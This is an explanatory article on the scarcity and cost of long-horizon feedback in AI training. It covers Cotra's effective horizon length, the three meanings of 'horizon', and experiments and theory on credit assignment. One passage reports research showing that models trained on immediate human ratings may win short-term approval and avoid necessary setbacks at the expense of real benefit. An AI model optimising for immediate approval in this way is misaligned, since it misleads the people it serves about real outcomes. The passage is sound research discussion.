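# Scarcity and cost of long-horizon feedback when training AI systems

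## What long-horizon feedback is and why it is scarce

In AI training, long-horizon feedback is a signal based on results that arrive long after the actions that caused them. The delays of most interest are months or years. Such feedback is rare in training, where most tasks can be judged within seconds or hours, for example by running a program's tests or asking a person to pick between two replies. A lot of the work people would like to give AI systems can't be judged that quickly. It may take a year to learn whether hiring someone or changing prices was a good idea.

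An assistant built on a large language model might help run a small company by answering customers, proposing prices, drafting agreements with suppliers and advising the owner on hiring. After a week, the owner and staff rate its work, and the developer trains on those ratings. But the assistant's purpose is to leave the company better off after a year than it would otherwise have been, and the ratings may not match that result. A deep discount that brings in many orders that week earns a high rating. If customers then learn to wait for discounts, the company suffers until the following spring, but the first week's ratings show no sign of this. Advice to drop a friendly client who costs more than he brings in would get a low rating that week but leave the company better off after a year.

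### How a model learns from feedback

Training a language model usually begins with pretraining on next-token prediction. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. This feedback is immediate and costs almost nothing, since the text itself contains the answer, and one page yields hundreds of corrections. A model can learn a good deal about slow processes this way, because the text includes company histories and bankruptcy filings that describe what happened over years, but the text does not include what happened after a particular assistant advised a particular business owner.

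In reinforcement learning, a model learns from feedback on its own actions. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a numerical score, called a reward, and the training procedure changes the parameters so that actions that led to a high reward become more likely. This changes the model's policy, the mapping from everything it has observed so far to the probabilities of its possible next actions. An episode is one complete attempt at a task during training, from its start to the feedback on it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents (models that act over many steps through software tools), defines the episode as ending earlier, when the attempt succeeds, fails or runs out of time. For a coding task, both definitions give the same endpoint. For the assistant, the endpoints can be most of a year apart, because its last action on a supplier contract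 may come in week one and the consequences in month eleven.

The training update depends on comparing attempts at the same task. If an assistant drafts eight replies to the same angry customer and each reply is scored, one common scheme raises the probability of the replies that scored above the average of the eight and lowers the probability of the others. This works because the developer can return to the same starting point for each attempt. Nobody can run the same company through the same year eight times, so after a good year it is unclear whether the assistant was responsible or a competitor happened to collapse.

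Rewards come from programs or from people. When a program can compute the reward, developers build environments, which are tasks or simulated workplaces with an automatic check. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, describe these environments as central to how leading companies now train their models. They cite a September 2025 press report that the AI company Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. For work that no program can score, developers use human ratings. People cannot rate every output that reinforcement learning generates, so developers collect a limited number of judgements, usually choices between two responses, and train a second model to predict them. This reward model then scores new outputs in place of the raters. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

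The raters judge quickly. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that such judgements capture a reaction at the moment of the interaction and do not measure how an output performs once somebody acts on it. By that standard, the assistant's one-week ratings are already unusually slow. A reward model also inherits whatever its raters overlook. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) warned that people tend to judge what is close in time, because it is easier, and that an agent trained on such judgements may avoid any step that usually counts as a setback, even when that step is the only way to reach a distant goal. The company ought to drop the client, for example, but doing so would usually count as a setback. The paper suggests having people judge long interactions as a whole, but concedes that feedback might then become scarce.

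*RLHS* (2025) provides some direct evidence that early ratings can diverge from later benefit. In its human study, participants rated a language model right after using it and again after being told how things had turned out. For the model trained on immediate ratings, the study found no significant correlation between the first rating and "true utility", the paper's measure of real benefit (p = 0.47). That model scored marginally higher on immediate satisfaction than one trained on feedback given with some hindsight. A missing correlation in one study of a small model is modest evidence. The experimenters also supplied the hindsight themselves, so the result bears only indirectly on feedback that takes a year to arrive.

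### Three meanings of "horizon"

Researchers use the word "horizon" for at least three quantities, and a good deal of confusion about long-horizon training comes from sliding between them.

One way to define a task's horizon is by its number of steps. Chen and colleagues define it as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions with the environment needed to complete the task, regardless of how long they take.

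Another is the calendar delay, the time it takes for the result to arrive. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a summary of research done at Epoch, similarly describes horizon length as the length of the feedback loops involved in learning a task. Someone balancing a pole on one hand learns within a second whether the last movement helped, while someone running a company may wait months or years. The piece puts the gap between the two tasks at up to eight orders of magnitude, which is about the ratio of a year (roughly 32 million seconds) to a third of a second.

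The last is human task time, how long a skilled person needs for the task. The widely cited "time horizon" of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is based on this quantity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation times human experts on its tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures difficulty, and METR (2026) stresses that it is not how long an AI system can work independently. Systems usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do. The time horizon also does not show how long the training episodes were. METR chooses self-contained tasks that a program can score, so a model can have a time horizon of many hours without anyone having tested it on a result that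 takes a month to appear.

Four jobs that the assistant might do show how far the three can diverge. The figures are rough and only for illustration.

| Job | Number of steps | Calendar delay | Human task time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a routine customer query | A few | Minutes | Ten minutes |
| Reconcile last year's invoices with the bank statements | Thousands | None: the books balance or they do not | Two weeks |
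| Advise the owner whether to sign a lease on a second shop | One decision | A year or more | An afternoon |
| Help to run the company for a year | Many thousands | A year | A year |

The invoice task is long by two of the measures, but a developer could train on it without any long-horizon feedback because the check runs as soon as the work ends. The lease task requires only one recommendation, which the assistant can produce in a minute, but nobody will know for a year whether the second shop covers its costs.

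The number of steps in a run is an unreliable measure of the task's length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them changed anything in the outside world, by renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. According to the paper, repeated failures can also stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, so a long record may reflect the agent's failures more than the length of the task.

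Simulation also separates simulated time from real time. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had language models run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million, and graded them on the cash left at the end. Costs are due immediately, while the revenue or reputation they buy may arrive weeks later, much as in the assistant's company. But the final figure is available when the run stops, without a wait of 500 real days. The best run of Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the test, cost $265 in model usage fees and ended with $12.6 million, against $15.8 million for a simple program that followed fixed rules. When the researchers shortened the simulation to 50 days, none of the models they tried finished above its starting cash. This suggests that length is not the only difficulty, although a shorter run also leaves less time for early spending to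 pay off.

Feedback is long-horizon when it arrives after a long calendar delay. The number of steps also matters, because tasks with late results often involve many actions, which create a separate difficulty.

### Why there is so little of it

Long-horizon feedback is scarce for four separate reasons.

1. Episodes with more steps take more computation: Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* put the answers that models then generated in training at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens each, and the episodes people hoped to train on next at 1 million to 100 million.
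2. Each outcome teaches less, because the procedure has to work out which of many earlier actions caused a single late reward, a problem known as credit assignment.
3. The developer has to wait for the world, and *KLong* (2026), a paper on training agents for very long tasks, already calls reinforcement learning on complete tasks infeasible when one attempt can take more than 12 hours, about a seven-hundredth of a year.
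4. Somebody has to pay to find out how things ended, and *Position* (2026), which argues for training models towards users' well-being, notes that preference labels from a single session are cheap while longer-run outcomes rarely get measured at all.

These obstacles vary separately. The lease advice takes little computation but a full year of waiting. Faster chips would make the long episodes in the first item cheaper to run, but the shop's annual accounts would not arrive any sooner. A simulator such as CEO-BENCH removes the wait, but its builders have to simulate customers and competitors accurately, or the model will learn to run a company unlike real ones. Measuring the outcome can be the most expensive part, even when waiting for it costs nothing. To score the assistant's year, someone must review the company's accounts and estimate how it would have done without the assistant, which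 probably means following similar companies that did not have it.

The shortage is worse for training than for evaluation. An owner can judge roughly whether the assistant was worth having from one year's figures. A developer who wants to improve the assistant needs many such results, because each update changes the policy only slightly. Some of those results must also come from the improved version, whose first year starts after the previous version's year has ended. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names health care and robotic manipulation as applications where the need for long-horizon data rules out reinforcement learning.

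How much this scarcity matters depends on how much long-horizon feedback a capable system needs. One well-known line of forecasting estimates this using an "effective horizon length", roughly the amount of experience a model must process to tell whether a small change to it helps or hurts. If that length is months for a task like managing a company, training could require an enormous amount of data. There is reason to doubt that so much is needed. In the discussion beneath *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, its author remarks that a person who learns to run a company probably gets much of the relevant feedback on timescales far shorter than months or years. For example, a supplier might accept or reject the terms of a deal the same afternoon. But the author adds that nobody knows how to break such a job down into these shorter feedback loops, or how much each one matters.

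When developers cannot get long-horizon feedback, they might use short-term feedback instead. They might train the assistant on hour-long tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to year-long ones, or reward it for something measurable in the first week, such as repeat orders, that tends to go with a good year. Both approaches assume a link between short-run and long-run performance, and checking that link requires following at least some companies for the full year.

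## The effective horizon length in compute-based forecasts

The best-known estimate of how much long-horizon feedback a capable system might need comes from Cotra's (2020) *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which tried to work out when developers would be able to afford "transformative AI", meaning a model that could make the economy grow about ten times as fast as before. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a model and compared that with how much developers could buy in each future year. She measured both in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Because no such model existed to measure, she started from biological quantities, such as the processing power of the human brain, which she called anchors.

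### The formula

Most of the forecast relies on one formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the amount of processing a model does in place of one second of human experience, however fast it runs. Cotra's central value is 10¹⁶ FLOP (a 1 followed by 16 zeros), ten times her central estimate for the brain.
- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per data point.
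- P is the number of parameters. Her central value is about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
- K and α are constants that describe how much data models need as they grow, based on results from existing models. She puts α at about 0.8, so a model with twice as many parameters needs about 1.7 times as many data points.

K × P^α gives the number of data points. With K = 1,700, the value in one of Cotra's worked examples, a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or roughly two per parameter. Multiplying by H gives the total experience, which is about 20 million years if each data point takes one subjective second and 650 trillion years if each takes a year. Multiplying that by F gives the training computation. Because the estimate is proportional to H, an error by a factor of 1,000 in H makes the estimate wrong by the same factor.

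### What H measures

The effective horizon length, H, is the average amount of data a model must process before it is clear, with a given level of confidence, whether a small change to the model makes its performance better or worse. Training consists of a very large number of these changes. When a model is learning to write grammatical English, the next word or two provides this feedback almost at once, but the feedback may take much longer when a model is learning to run a company.

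AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her list of things that can lengthen H. Accurate feedback may be rare, and the substitutes for it may be noisy or biased. The consequences of an action may take a long time to play out or depend heavily on chance. Some situations may be very rare but matter a great deal.

This means H can be longer than an episode. Suppose an episode lasts one year, and a small change to the company assistant would raise a firm's yearly profit by 1%, while luck typically moves the profit by 10% in either direction. A developer who compared the old and new versions on profits alone would need about 800 company-years of each to distinguish the difference from chance (at two standard errors), so H would be far longer than one year.

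H can also be much shorter than the calendar delay. With the lease advice, the assistant finishes its work long before the result arrives. Cotra points out that in such cases the model needs to run only at the start of the episode, which could greatly reduce H because she expects the environment to take less compute to run than the model. The developer still waits a year for the result, but the formula does not include that wait. A compute-based forecast can therefore show that a task needs little compute even when its feedback arrives very slowly.

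Readers have reasonably complained that the units of H are confusing. The definition refers to an amount of data, which suggests tokens or bits, but the formula uses seconds. To convert between them, one estimates how long a person would take to process the data. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens. Cotra converts this into about 100 billion subjective seconds, or some 3,000 years of reading at a typical human pace. The conversion is reasonable for text, but it is harder to say how many subjective seconds a model spends on a spreadsheet that a person would only skim.

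The formula only needs the length of a data point, but Cotra defines H through small changes to the model, probably because a data point has no obvious size outside tasks such as labelling pictures. A year of running a company could count as one data point or as ten thousand. Under Cotra's definition, a data point is as much experience as it takes to judge one change. In Epoch AI's summary of the forecast, one data point in a long-horizon case can last multiple years.

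### Three ranges and their cost

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. She split this span into three ranges and estimated the training computation for each. She also gave each range a probability of containing the H of the successful approach that needs the least computation. Within a range, she treated each tenfold interval of H as equally likely.

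| Range | H, in subjective time | Median H | Median training computation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to about 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long | "8.8 hours" to about 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |

The lower limit of the long range, printed as 8.8 hours, is almost certainly a misprint. It equals the median of the medium range, so the two ranges overlap. Cotra says that each range covers three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000), but 8.8 hours to 32 years covers about four and a half, and its median would be around two months. Starting the long range at 1.7 weeks, where the medium range ends, gives the right width and the stated median of one year.

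Cotra assigned the remaining 35% to estimates based on the human genome, a human lifetime and the whole of evolution, and to the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough. Multiplying the central values does not give exactly her medians, presumably because she combined full probability distributions. For the short range, the multiplication gives about 2 × 10³² FLOP.

No one could have afforded any of these amounts of compute in 2020. At Cotra's price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, even the short-range median would have cost $100 trillion. Her forecast therefore depended on cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets, and H determined how far those trends had to continue before training became affordable.

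She thought the medium range most likely because she expected developers to find shortcuts. They might reward early signs of a good result or rely on skills learned over short periods to carry over to longer ones. If H would be several months without such methods, she found it plausible that the methods could reduce it by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Reaching the short range would require reducing it by a factor of 100,000 or more. She also considered training that mixes short and long episodes, where H depends heavily on how many long ones the model needs.

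### The argument from evolution

The main argument for an H of months or years is Cotra's view that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. It would need to do jobs that its training data did not fully represent, or take in new ideas in a research field faster than human colleagues could explain them.

Standard training is far less efficient than that. People generally practise StarCraft for a few years to reach a professional level, while the AlphaStar model trained on 400,000 subjective years of play. Researchers had used stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a model's parameters, for decades without making it dramatically more data-efficient. Cotra doubted that anyone would soon hand-write a learning procedure as data-efficient as human learning. She expected developers to turn to meta-learning, in which they train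 a model on many instances of learning something new until it develops its own, better way of learning.

Evolution probably selected animals for their ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting several months or years on average. If natural selection took about a generation to compare two learners, a developer might need to run two slightly different models for a similar amount of subjective time to tell which learns better. Cotra called this a "naive" default. She treated it as separate from, and more likely than, the hypothesis that training would take as much computation as evolution did.

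In her sketch of such training, many copies of a model compete and cooperate in simulated worlds, in episodes that last several subjective years. The copies would have to run much faster than people to keep the training from taking too long, and people could take part in only a tiny share of it.

### The video-game example

Cotra also applied the formula to a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. People take several hours to learn a game well, and she set H at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. She assumed a model somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. The calculation then runs as follows:

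1. The number of data points is 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁰.
2. Each data point costs 3,600 × 10¹¹ = 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.
3. The total is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost around $200 million at her 2020 price.

The expression printed in the forecast has 10¹¹ where the parameter count should be, which would give about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a cost of nearly $4 billion. Her reported result requires 3 × 10⁹, so the error is in the printed expression, not her conclusion.

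Cotra thought nobody had demonstrated this ability by 2020 because a model that learns video games quickly was not worth $200 million. She used the same reasoning against her genome-based estimate, which assumes that a model needs only about as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Training would then have cost only $2 million to $3 million, so she took the lack of a successful demonstration as substantial evidence against the estimate.

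High cost is a weaker explanation today. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, estimates that training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP and that the computation used in the largest training runs has since grown by a factor of 3.6 a year. At that rate, the largest runs would have passed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 2024. A large developer could now afford to train a model of this kind and test whether the formula is roughly right.

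The example also reveals a weakness in the argument from evolution. H is one hour here because a game takes hours to learn, whatever the length of an animal generation. A developer can test what a model has learned as soon as the lesson is over. Evolution could favour good learners only through their survival and reproduction, which also depended on disease, predators and luck. Cotra makes a related point about the compute needed to repeat evolution, noting that the natural signal was often very noisy and that developers could design cleaner tests of the behaviour they want. The length of a generation may therefore reflect how evolution selects more than how long it takes to compare two learners. The argument is stronger for skills that take a person months to learn, because the lesson itself is long.

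People also make plans that extend beyond their own lifetimes. Cotra mentions this as a reason to expect that some behaviour learned over shorter periods will work over longer ones. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* provides some experimental support. Agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer ones without further training, though the paper measures length by the number of steps.

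In 2022 Cotra dropped the assumption that the first transformative systems would need to learn as efficiently as people. She had come to think that speeding up AI research might be enough, and that coding models could do this with short-horizon training, on tasks similar to those in their training data. She had still not seen much evidence that meta-learning on long tasks could be done with little compute. The argument from evolution may therefore hold for efficient learners but not for the first systems with a very large effect on the economy.

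### Why H is hard to measure

The formula would be more useful if someone could measure H for a particular task. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* examines whether this is possible. The hypothesis is that the compute needed to train a model on a task depends on model size and the task's horizon length, with the same exponent on model size for every task. The review's conclusion, which its author calls weak, is that the hypothesis may be true but is very hard to use for numerical forecasts.

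Theory gives some support to the assumption that data requirements grow with model size and task length. Several results in statistical learning theory suggest that the amount of data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, which would make the exponent 1 instead of Cotra's 0.8. Some results in reinforcement learning also imply that longer tasks need proportionally more samples, because the training signal becomes noisier. Other theoretical analyses reach different conclusions, and researchers dispute how well classical learning theory applies to deep learning.

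The experimental evidence is less clear, because researchers have measured very different exponents for different kinds of data. The author suspects that many of these measurements are wrong because the experiments used suboptimal training settings, as later work showed for language. Chinchilla, the most careful large-scale measurement for language, did find an exponent of 1. But if leading research teams can get the exponent wrong for well-studied tasks, a reliable measurement of H for something like managing a company seems unlikely soon.

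Even a correct measurement would apply to only one way of training. Developers can first train a model on a related task, or start with easy versions of a task and move to harder ones. Most of the training then has a short horizon, and the long task itself needs relatively little data. Applying the long task's horizon to the whole training run will therefore overestimate the computation required. Language model pretraining, for example, has a horizon of one token, while later training from human feedback arguably has a longer one. The author suggested estimating the computation for each stage separately but had not tested the idea.

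In the comments, a reader checked the argument by factoring Cotra's median of roughly 10³⁵ FLOP. Dividing out about 10¹⁶ for computation per subjective second and 10⁵ for the horizon length leaves 10¹⁴ data points, or about one per parameter. The reader then tried exponents of 0.3 and 1.6, roughly the lowest and highest in the review's graph, and estimated by quick mental arithmetic that the number of data points could be anywhere from 10⁷ to 10²⁴. The reader considered this enormous uncertainty the main point.

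The author replied that it was not, and put the chance that the exponent is 1 at more than 50%, but said that H would be hard to estimate even then. One method is to run scaling experiments on the task, but probably only a handful of organisations can do this accurately, and only for training methods that already exist. The other is to think about how quickly feedback arrives, which tends to give too high a figure when much of the useful feedback comes early, as it does in running a company.

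The author advised keeping Cotra's broad spread of horizons and perhaps leaning towards the shorter ones, since researchers had already turned many long-horizon problems into short ones. One example is expert iteration, in which a model uses a slow search to find good answers and then learns to produce them directly. The reader had more confidence in the measured scaling laws but agreed that long-horizon tasks might need less data than the formula implies. This was a major reason the reader expected transformative AI much sooner than Cotra did.

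### How the forecast has fared

The forecast centred on the 2050s, which is now implausibly late according to Astral Codex Ten. Most of the error came from two factors other than H. Cotra left out the trend towards longer training runs, and she badly underestimated algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She was close on how fast companies would increase their spending and how fast computation would get cheaper. According to the retrospective, her figure for algorithmic progress was about 30% a year, and the actual figure was 200%. She based her estimate mainly on one study of image classifiers, and had said she had researched this part of the model least.

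Effective computation, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the methods, therefore grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. Faster growth makes a given amount of computation available sooner, but H affects how much is needed. The table below shows how long it would take to get from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to each of Cotra's medians at constant growth rates. This is much simpler than her own model, which did not assume constant growth.

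| Range for H | Median requirement | At the expected 3.6× a year | At the observed 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10³¹ FLOP | 14 years | 8 years |
| Medium | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 21 years | 11 years |
| Long | 10³⁸ FLOP | 27 years | 15 years |

Astral Codex Ten argues that the choice between horizons turned out to matter little. The very high and very low estimates roughly cancel, so using only the estimate based on a horizon of hours to days barely changes the overall date. That is true of the average, but H still matters because the short and long ranges are about seven years apart even at the faster growth rate, and the gap widens if growth slows.

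The two kinds of error partly overlap, because a better curriculum that reduces the need for long episodes shortens H but could also count as algorithmic progress. Cotra expected developers to get better at using such methods and wrote that a more accurate model would make short horizons more likely over time.

The retrospective is less convincing when it judges the horizon estimates directly. It notes that models can already complete many tasks that take people hours, as measured by METR's time horizon, and concludes that this rules out the estimate based on seconds. But METR measures performance after training, while H is a property of the training itself. A model could learn entirely from feedback that arrives within seconds and still complete a task that takes a person a day, if the skills carried over.

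If anything, these results favour a shorter H. In a discussion of METR's early results, AI Futures Project guessed that perhaps 90% of training was next-token prediction, 9% was simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% was everything else. If that is roughly right, short-horizon feedback has made models more capable than the argument from evolution would suggest. But those percentages are a guess, and results on METR's tasks may not carry over to work that is harder to check.

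She most recently discussed long tasks in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), written after she had joined METR. A model had just reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, and she now considered her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year implausibly low. She argues that very few tasks are inherently a year long. Several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug, but a software project that would take one person many months usually consists of parts that each take a few weeks. If large projects could be completely split up this way, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size. She doubts that this will fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding all of it, and splitting up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

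This argument concerns human task time and bears on H only indirectly. It is most useful when each part of a project can be checked as soon as it is finished, as with software that has good tests. Splitting the lease decision into smaller parts would not make its result known any sooner.

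## Why a delayed outcome teaches less

Cotra's formula multiplies training computation by H, so a task with a horizon 1,000 times longer takes 1,000 times as much computation to learn. Researchers have examined part of this assumption in experiments and in mathematical theory. They measure the horizon in steps and ask how much more data a learner needs when it credits a reward to many earlier actions instead of only the last one. The main experiment found that the amount of data needed rises linearly with the horizon, but some of the theory suggests that it hardly rises.

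### How irrelevant actions add noise

Developers usually train language models on rewards with a policy gradient method, which favours attempts that score above the average of comparable ones. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus that average. For each action in the attempt, the method computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to make that action more likely. It then moves the parameters along all these gradients in proportion to the advantage, or in the opposite direction if the advantage is negative.

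If the only reward comes at the end, every action gets the same advantage. Suppose the company assistant has a good week because it corrected a pricing error on Monday. Training will also reinforce the clumsy email it sent on Tuesday. In some other week a similar email will accompany a bad result, and training will make such emails less likely. Over many episodes these accidental changes cancel out, while the changes that favour correcting errors add up. The more irrelevant actions there are, the more data this cancelling takes.

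Suppose an episode consists of 101 unrelated choices, each between a better option worth one point and a worse option worth nothing, and the assistant starts by choosing at random. If it saw the points for each choice, it could find the better option by trying both once. If it sees only the total, the other 100 choices typically move the score by about 5 points in either direction, which makes a one-point difference hard to detect. It would need about 400 episodes for that difference to reach two standard errors, and about 4,000 if there were 1,001 choices. Each episode provides evidence on all the choices at once, so the assistant needs fewer episodes per choice than these figures suggest.

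Noise can also build up after a single action, because a longer delay leaves more time for unrelated events to obscure the action's effect. The assistant recommends the lease on a second shop only once, but over the following year changing interest rates affect the shop's accounts, and a new competitor across the street may too.

### The digit-labelling experiment

The effect of the horizon alone is hard to measure because tasks with longer horizons usually differ in other ways too. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only how training assigned credit.

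Their task used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At each step the model sees a random digit, names it, and immediately receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its answer has no influence on which digit comes next, so each reward depends on exactly one action. The researchers then had the training procedure credit each reward to all earlier actions as well. The credit shrinks by a factor of γ for every step back, where

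γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

and h is the horizon length in steps. When h is 1, γ is 0 and only the right action gets credit. When h is 256, the longest horizon they tried, γ is about 0.992, and an action still gets nearly half credit for a reward that arrives 100 steps later. All of that extra credit is a mistake. The researchers trained networks of many sizes, the largest with 512 times as many parameters as the smallest, for about 34 million steps each.

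They also predicted the result mathematically. For a simple policy gradient method on a task of this kind, the covariance of the gradient is approximately

Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

The covariance describes how widely the estimated gradient scatters around its true value. Σ is the scatter the task would produce even with perfect credit assignment, and Π sets the scale of the scatter that comes from crediting the wrong actions. Neither depends on h. The expression in brackets is 0 when h is 1, about 8 when h is 10 and about 254 when h is 256, so it grows almost linearly except at the shortest horizons.

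The expression in brackets comes from the variance of the irrelevant rewards. A reward that arrives k steps after an action has weight γᵏ in that action's credit. The variances of independent rewards add in proportion to their squared weights, so the irrelevant rewards contribute γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …, which sums to γ²/(1 − γ²). Substituting the definition of γ gives (h + 1/h − 2)/4, and Π absorbs the factor of 4.

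A training procedure can offset noisier gradients by averaging over more data. If the variance doubles, doubling the number of samples in each update restores the original precision. The number of samples needed to reach a given level of performance should therefore be

a + b·h

where a is what the task would need without the mistaken credit and b is the cost of each additional step of horizon. Both depend on the size of the model and on the target performance.

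Hilton and colleagues tested this by counting the steps each network needed to reach 99% accuracy. The counts closely followed a straight line, though less so for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, the number of steps fell slightly as the horizon lengthened, and the researchers suspected that some of their training settings were poorly tuned there.

The constant a matters a good deal for forecasts like Cotra's, in which the data requirement is proportional to the horizon. Suppose a is 1,000 times b. Extending the horizon from 1 step to 100 raises the data requirement by only about 10%. Extending it from 10,000 steps to 100,000 raises the requirement about ninefold, because b·h is by then much larger than a. The requirement eventually grows in proportion to the horizon, as Cotra assumed, but a particular task may never reach horizons long enough for this to happen.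 Hilton and colleagues said it was unclear whether a becomes negligible in any realistic task.

### The effect on scaling laws

The same paper examined whether a longer horizon changes how data requirements grow with model size. Scores in a game need not improve smoothly with training, so the researchers defined a model's "intrinsic performance", I, as the least computation with which any model of the same family could reach its score. They found that I approximately follows

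I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of steps of experience, and the remaining symbols are constants fitted separately for each environment. It follows that the best model size for a computation budget C grows in proportion to C raised to some power. The power is the exponent of the scaling law, and the number that multiplies it is the coefficient.

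In the digit task, a longer horizon mostly changed the coefficient. Small and large networks needed more computation by a similar factor. The exponent also appeared to change a little, but the larger networks had not trained long enough at the longer horizons for a reliable measurement. The similar factor across sizes supports the structure of Cotra's formula, where H multiplies the whole estimate and leaves the exponent on model size unchanged.

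The exponents ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8 across the digit task, several simple video games and Dota 2, a competitive strategy game. In Cotra's terms, the number of data points would grow as the number of parameters raised to a power between 0.25 and 1.5. Her value of 0.8 falls inside that range, but the range is too wide to confirm it, and Hilton and colleagues advised against relying on their exact figures.

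The coefficients varied far more than the exponents. Dota 2 and the digit task with a horizon of 1 had very similar exponents, but a model of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 to use computation efficiently. Earlier work on generative models found a factor of only about 20 between small images and language. A longer horizon is a plausible reason for the factor of 2,000, since a move in Dota 2 may affect the outcome only much later. But the two tasks differ in nearly every other way, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the horizon.

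Hilton and colleagues also speculated that a task's horizon can change during training. The horizon may depend on the delay between the actions the model is currently learning and their reward, and models tend to learn skills with quick feedback first. The company assistant, for example, would probably learn to write replies that customers accept before it learned which clients to keep. If so, estimates of training cost based on early progress would be too low.

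The digit task leaves out two important features of most long tasks. First, an action changes what happens next. A discount offered today affects which customers come back in the spring, whereas mislabelling one digit has no effect on the next. Second, the system has to explore, trying different actions to find any that work. Even a poor digit classifier guesses right about one time in ten, so it always has some successes to learn from, but an assistant that never produces a profitable year has none. The straight line therefore shows only the effect of not knowing which actions deserve credit, and a real task may take more training for both reasons.

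### Theoretical results that seem to disagree

Theorists have asked a similar question about a simplified environment called a Markov decision process, which has a fixed list of states and a fixed list of actions. At each step the learner chooses an action, and the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and that action. The learner does not know these probabilities in advance. An episode lasts H steps (H here is a number of steps, unlike Cotra's H). The question is how many episodes the learner needs to find a policy whose expected total reward is within a small amount, ε, of the best possible.

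In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal posed an open problem about how the number of episodes needed for learning depends on H, the number of steps in an episode. They proposed limiting the total reward in an episode to between 0 and 1 whatever its length, so that a long episode would not count as harder merely because its rewards add up to more. They conjectured that the number of episodes needed must still grow polynomially with H, for example in proportion to it. Every algorithm known at the time needed at least that many, but nobody had proved that all algorithms must.

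The conjecture turned out to be false. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, presented an algorithm for which the number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of H. Leaving out smaller factors, it needs at most about

|S|⁵ |A|⁴ (log H)³ / ε³

episodes, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. If episodes grow from 100 steps to a million, the term in H increases by a factor of 27, although each episode is 10,000 times longer.

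The algorithm reuses data. Whenever the learner takes an action in a state, it records the reward and the next state. To estimate how well an untried policy would do, it finds the action that policy takes in the starting state, picks an unused record of that action, moves to the recorded next state and repeats. An episode assembled this way follows the same probabilities as a real one. The learner runs a real episode only if it would otherwise run out of records too often. Wang and colleagues also showed how to draw up a finite list of policies that always includes a nearly optimal one, so the learner can evaluate each one and choose the best.

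A year later, Li, Wang and Yang (2021) removed the remaining logarithm in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, with an algorithm whose number of episodes does not depend on H. But that number grows roughly as (|S||A|)^|S|, with an unspecified constant in the exponent. With 10 states and 5 actions, and taking that constant as 1, this is about 10¹⁷ episodes. The paper also cites a 2020 algorithm by other researchers that keeps some logarithms of H but needs far fewer episodes, about 10,000 for the same problem with ε at 0.1, ignoring logarithmic factors.

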